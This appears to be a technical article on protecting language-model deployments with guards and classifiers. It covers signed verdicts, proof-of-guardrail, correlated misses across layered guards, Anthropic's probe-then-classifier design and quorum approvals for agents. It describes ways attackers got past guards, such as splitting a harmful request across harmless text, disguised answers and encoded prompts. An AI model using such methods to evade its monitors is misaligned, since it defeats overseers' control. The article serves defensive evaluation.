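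Restricting network access adds protection if someone steals a key. On a self-hosted server, the operator can set the firewall to accept only connections from the proxy. Some cloud providers also let customers restrict an account to a private connection, so a stolen key doesn't work from elsewhere. These restrictions control where requests come from, but they don't ensure that the guard has read them, because a request that the proxy forwards with its filter switched off arrives from the same address.

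When the provider enforces the guard, developers don't have to configure it in each application, so it still applies if a team forgets about it. In Google's version, called floor settings, an administrator sets minimum rules for a project, and Model Armor blocks Gemini requests that break them without any change to application code. Provider-side enforcement covers only the models and content types the provider supports, and the customer has to trust that the provider ran the check.

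Signed verdicts let the model's server check that the guard approved a request. The guard signs a short statement containing a fingerprint of the request, the verdict, the time and a single-use number. The server answers only requests with a valid statement. If a client changes the text after the check, the fingerprint no longer matches. The signature proves that someone with the guard's signing key approved this exact text, so anyone who steals the key can approve any request. It doesn't prove that the verdict was right or that the guard was running the correct software.

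An operator can also put the check in front of the systems an agent acts on. A payment system that refuses orders without a signed approval is protected no matter which model produced the order, even one an employee downloaded. Such a check resembles Anderson's reference monitor, which controlled access to data and devices, more closely than a conversation filter does. It does not prevent harm from text alone, such as dangerous instructions.

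### Proof that a guard ran

Conversely, users may have to trust an operator's claim that a guard checked an answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets users verify such a claim without seeing how the developer's agent works (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*).

1. The developer loads a public program, which includes the guard, into a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the developer can't secretly change.
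2. The environment records a fingerprint of the program as it loads. The developer's private agent loads afterwards and can communicate only through the program.
3. For each answer, the environment signs a statement with the program's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the question and answer.
4. The user calculates the same fingerprints from the public code and the conversation, and checks the signature against a key that the cloud provider publishes.

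If everything matches, the program with the guard in it produced that answer to that question. The researchers tried to cheat by changing the guard's code, the signed statement or the answer. The verification caught all ten changes to the code, all 100 changes to the signed statement and all 100 changes to the answer.

The protected environment made the system slower and more expensive. Llama Guard 3's check took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42, and writing an answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing the signed statement added 0.1 seconds, and a user could verify it in 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.19 an hour, or about $140 a month. That is about 18 times the price of an ordinary server that could run the same agent, because the protected area needs far more memory. A business could easily afford this for an important service, but a hobbyist might not.

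Jin and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the proof is equally valid when the guard wrongly allows an answer. A dishonest developer can study the public guard and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. The agent might also take over the program from inside if the program has a flaw.

Users also have to trust the cloud provider that signs the statements and any outside service that the program calls. In the experiment, the guard was such a service, because Llama Guard ran on another company's servers. The proof covered the code that sent text to Llama Guard and acted on its verdict, but not the model itself. Running the guard inside the protected environment would extend the proof to the model, but would require a larger and more expensive machine.

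This system lets users check the operator, but it doesn't stop them from sending requests elsewhere. A company could use the same technique in the other direction by having its model server accept requests only from a proxy that proves it is running an approved guard. Checking this proof would reveal more than checking a network address, because an altered guard would have a different fingerprint. Jin and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. It also wouldn't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from running a server that requires no proof.

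## Several guards: independent checks and shared faults

Operators usually respond to an imperfect guard by adding another. If two guards each miss one harmful request in ten, and they fail independently, only one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends this to any number of layers by multiplying their miss rates. The calculation holds only if the layers fail for different reasons. If two guards have the same blind spot, the second doesn't stop the requests that the first misses because of it.

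### What a second guard adds

Suppose that each guard misses a share *p* of harmful requests. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the guards fail independently and 1 if they always miss the same requests. Then

share missed by both = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

If each guard misses 10% of harmful requests (*p* = 10%) and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of them. If their misses have a correlation of *r* = 0.5, both miss 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 5.5%. The second guard then removes 4.5 percentage points of misses, half the 9 points it would remove if the guards were independent. When one guard misses a request, the other also misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%.

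*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the more general form for guards with different miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂: *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). It applies when both guards read the same input, so it can mislead if one guard changes the text before the other reads it.

Guards can have correlated misses without sharing any parts, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose 20% of harmful requests are hard, and each guard independently misses half of those and none of the rest. Each guard misses 10% of harmful requests overall, but both miss 20% × 25%, or 5%. The correlation between their misses is 0.44.

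### Rules for combining verdicts

An operator with two guards can block a request when either guard flags it, or only when both do. With three guards, the operator can block a request when a majority flag it. In the table, each guard is assumed to miss 10% of harmful requests, wrongly block 0.5% of harmless ones and be available 99.9% of the time. A missing verdict counts as a vote to block.

| Rule | Missed, *r* = 0 | Missed, *r* = 0.5 | False blocks, *r* = 0 | False blocks, *r* = 0.5 | Availability |
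|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| Two guards, either blocks | 1% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | 99.8% |
| Two guards, both must block | 19% | 14.5% | 0.0025% | 0.25% | 99.9999% |
| Three guards, majority | 2.8% | 5.5–14.5% | 0.0075% | 0.25–0.75% | 99.9997% |

Blocking a request when either guard flags it gives the fewest misses, but it nearly doubles the false blocks and the downtime. On the earlier service, with 100 harmful requests in a million, an independent second guard would catch nine more harmful requests a day and wrongly block about 5,000 more harmless ones. At *r* = 0.5 for both kinds of error, it would catch 4.5 more and wrongly block about 2,500 more. The ratio of extra catches to extra false blocks is the same, but the operator pays the same amount for a second guard that adds half as many catches.

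If a system blocks only what both guards flag, false blocks almost disappear but misses rise. Availability improves because if one guard is down, the other can still decide.

A majority vote of three guards does better than a single guard on every measure in the table if the guards are independent, but it can do worse if their failures are correlated. At a correlation of *r* = 0.5 between each pair, the majority could miss anywhere from 5.5% to 14.5% of harmful requests, depending on how often all three guards fail together. The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often that happens.

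### How often models and guards fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' mistakes on two public leaderboards. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

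When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

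These percentages can't be used as *r* in the formula because they describe which wrong answer two models chose, not how often both were wrong. A guard can get a harmful request wrong in only one way, by allowing it. The study gives a reason to doubt that different models are independent, but it doesn't measure guards.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge gave weaker models credit for wrong answers that it would have chosen itself, which inflated scores most for models from the judge's own company. A guard built on the same family as the model it checks might likewise be too lenient. But the test used knowledge questions, and recognising harm may depend on different abilities.

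*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five guards on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should have been blocked. One guard was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Both models missed 5.2% of them, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was about 0.43, close to the 0.5 in the example above.

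Pairing the rules with one of these judges worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, so if their misses were independent of the judge's, both would miss 1.4%. Yang measured 1.3%, but that is only seven actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and any judge but did not establish independence.

Combining judges from different suppliers brought no clear gain. Yang calculated how many independent layers would miss as much as each pair did. If a referral to a human counts as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

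A guard's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other guards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but at least one judge in any group of three already caught each harmful action that the new rules caught. An operator choosing a second guard should therefore look at how many of the first guard's misses it catches. Fixed rules can also be weak even when they are independent, and they missed 53% of the harmful actions in a separate set drawn mostly from areas they didn't cover.

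Nobody in Yang's test was trying to fool the guards. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them and then concentrate on fooling the judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, against attackers who adapted to the defences. The safeguards included a guard model with eight billion parameters, two detectors that read the protected model's activations, and a filter for improbable text. The main attack succeeded on 74% of harmful tasks with no safeguards, 3% with the guard model alone, and 2% with all seven. The difference between the last two results is too small to distinguish from chance.

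Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let 57% of attacks through, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. The rate predicted from separate tests of each safeguard was 47%. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

The extra layers made false refusals much more common. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, while tests of each safeguard alone had predicted 60%. The combination refused 23 of the 100 prompts even though no single safeguard had refused them. Two of the safeguards change how the protected model produces its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

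Part of the correlation in both experiments came from the difficulty of the requests. In Yang's data, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, it accounted for 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards. Switching to a judge from another supplier may do little to reduce misses on difficult requests.

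### Anthropic's layered classifiers

Layering can also save compute when a lightweight check selects what a more compute-intensive one reads, as in Claude Code's auto mode. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces this design to a 2001 method for finding objects in images.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a design for language models. The first version of Anthropic's design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the answer as the model wrote it. The two classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

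Further testing for the 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, showed that an attacker could get past both classifiers. The attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless text to pass the input check, and have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the question. Anthropic therefore replaced both with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation. In this case, one guard with more context appeared to work better than two that each checked only half the exchange.

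This classifier cost 50% more to run than the original pair, so Anthropic added a cheaper stage in front. In the final version:

1. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, scores every exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, which happens in about 5.5% of exchanges, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation and the answer so far.
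3. The system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

On a million exchanges, the expensive classifier would read about 55,000, and the system would refuse about 500.

The classifier checks only the requests that the probe escalates, so it can't correct the probe's misses. This works much like requiring both guards to block a request, which raises misses. Anthropic limits this by setting the probe's threshold low, because a false alarm at that stage only leads to a second check.

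The table compares four designs. Testers tried to find attacks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computation, compared with the first design | Real traffic refused | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
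|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The fall in cost is large and convincing, but refusals improved less than the headline figures suggest. The 2026 paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, although its own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

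The security results are good, but the tests found too few vulnerabilities to rank the designs with confidence. At the first design's rate, we would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different questions and rewards. In about 1,700 hours of work, no tester found a single attack that got answers to all eight questions from the final version. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such attacks against the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

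Anthropic built all of these classifiers as well as the models they protect, and the larger classifiers belong to the same Claude family as those models. The results show that a guard from the same family can work well. They don't show whether an equally capable guard from another family would catch more, because Anthropic didn't test one.

The errors of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated than those of two classifiers, although Anthropic trained the probe and the classifier on similar data. Combining their scores stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers of different sizes, and used less compute.

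### Quorums that account for correlation

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, June 2026) proposes that an AI agent should need a quorum, or required set of approvals, before changing a company's cloud systems, for example by deleting backups or opening a firewall. A panel of models reviews each proposed change. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.

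Each reviewer signs its vote. A separate program carries out the change only if the weighted approvals reach a threshold, no reviewer in a critical role objected with high confidence, and the estimated correlation between any two reviewers' errors is below a limit. Riskier changes require larger panels, a higher approval threshold and a lower correlation limit.

He and Yu have tested the design only in their own prototype, on 500 synthetic scenarios built from templates. An agent checking its own proposals approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the full panel approved 0.3%, or about two of 600 trials. The panel also rejected fewer safe changes (3.1% versus 8.7%). It typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds, which is acceptable for a database migration but slow for a chatbot.

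A panel of reviewers that all used the same model approved 21.0% of unsafe changes, which was no better than a single agent. A panel of mixed models still approved 14.8% when He and Yu gave the reviewers generic roles instead of specialised ones, so much of the benefit may come from telling each reviewer what to look for.

They also simulated different levels of correlation between reviewers' errors. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% when errors were independent to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at a correlation of 1. The design depends on knowing how correlated the errors are, which is hard to estimate. He and Yu set aside 100 scenarios for calibration, ten of them ambiguous. A reviewer that was wrong 10% of the time would make about nine errors on the other 90, spread over three subject areas, which is far too few to tell how often two reviewers fail together. He and Yu acknowledge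 that estimates for pairs can also miss failures involving three or more reviewers.

The prototype is evidence that the idea can work on ordinary mistakes, but it does not yet show whether the idea works in a live system or when someone plants text to sway the reviewers. He and Yu list such text as a remaining risk.

Their follow-up in July, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), treats the use of different providers or prompts as only a hypothesis that guards are independent. In September, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) added that different models can fail together when they read the same faulty evidence. If a forged invoice lists an account as a supplier's, three excellent models may all approve the payment. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that, at equal safety, a rule counting separate sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments,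 while the best rule counting votes blocked 7.4%.

### Which differences help

Two guards can differ in several ways, and each protects against different faults.

| Difference | Faults the guards no longer share | Faults they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Weaknesses of one technique, such as gaps in a list of rules | Content that neither guard reads; harms missing from the operator's policy |
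| Training data | Gaps in one set of examples | Requests that are hard for any guard; a common base model |
| Supplier | One company's outage, bad update or break-in | Base models, public datasets and cloud services that both companies use |
| Privileges | Theft of keys or logs through either guard | Wrong verdicts |
| Infrastructure | Failure of one server or network | Wrong verdicts; a bad file sent to both |

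Using guards that work by different methods is the best-supported way to reduce shared misses, based on the results for Yang's rules and Anthropic's probe. None of these experiments varied training data alone, so the effect of using different data is less certain. It probably helps most when one guard's training data covers a language or subject that the other's lacks.

Guards from different suppliers can still share faults. *GuardReasoner* (2025) notes that Nvidia built its first Aegis Guard on Meta's Llama Guard, so a company that bought both would have had two guards with largely the same foundation. Developing guards separately doesn't ensure that their faults differ, either. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which He and Yu cite, programs that different teams had written independently still failed together. A weakness can also be common to guards across the market. *TRACE*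 (2026) tested 18 guard models and found that encoding a harmful prompt made its intent harder for them to detect.

Giving guards separate privileges and infrastructure limits the damage when one breaks, though it doesn't change any verdicts. If one guard can change the other's settings, an attacker who takes over the first can switch off the second.

Running identical copies of a guard on separate servers protects against outages but not missed attacks, because the copies make the same mistakes. Using two different guards, either of which can block, reduces misses but adds downtime. An operator who needs both kinds of protection can run two copies of each guard. If each copy is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently, the whole arrangement is available about 99.9998% of the time.

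Before paying for a second guard, an operator can measure the correlation between the two guards' misses by sending 1,000 harmful test prompts to both. If each guard misses 100, about 10 prompts would get past both if the misses were independent, and about 55 if the correlation were 0.5. The operator should repeat the test after either supplier changes its base model, because the change can leave both guards built on the same model.
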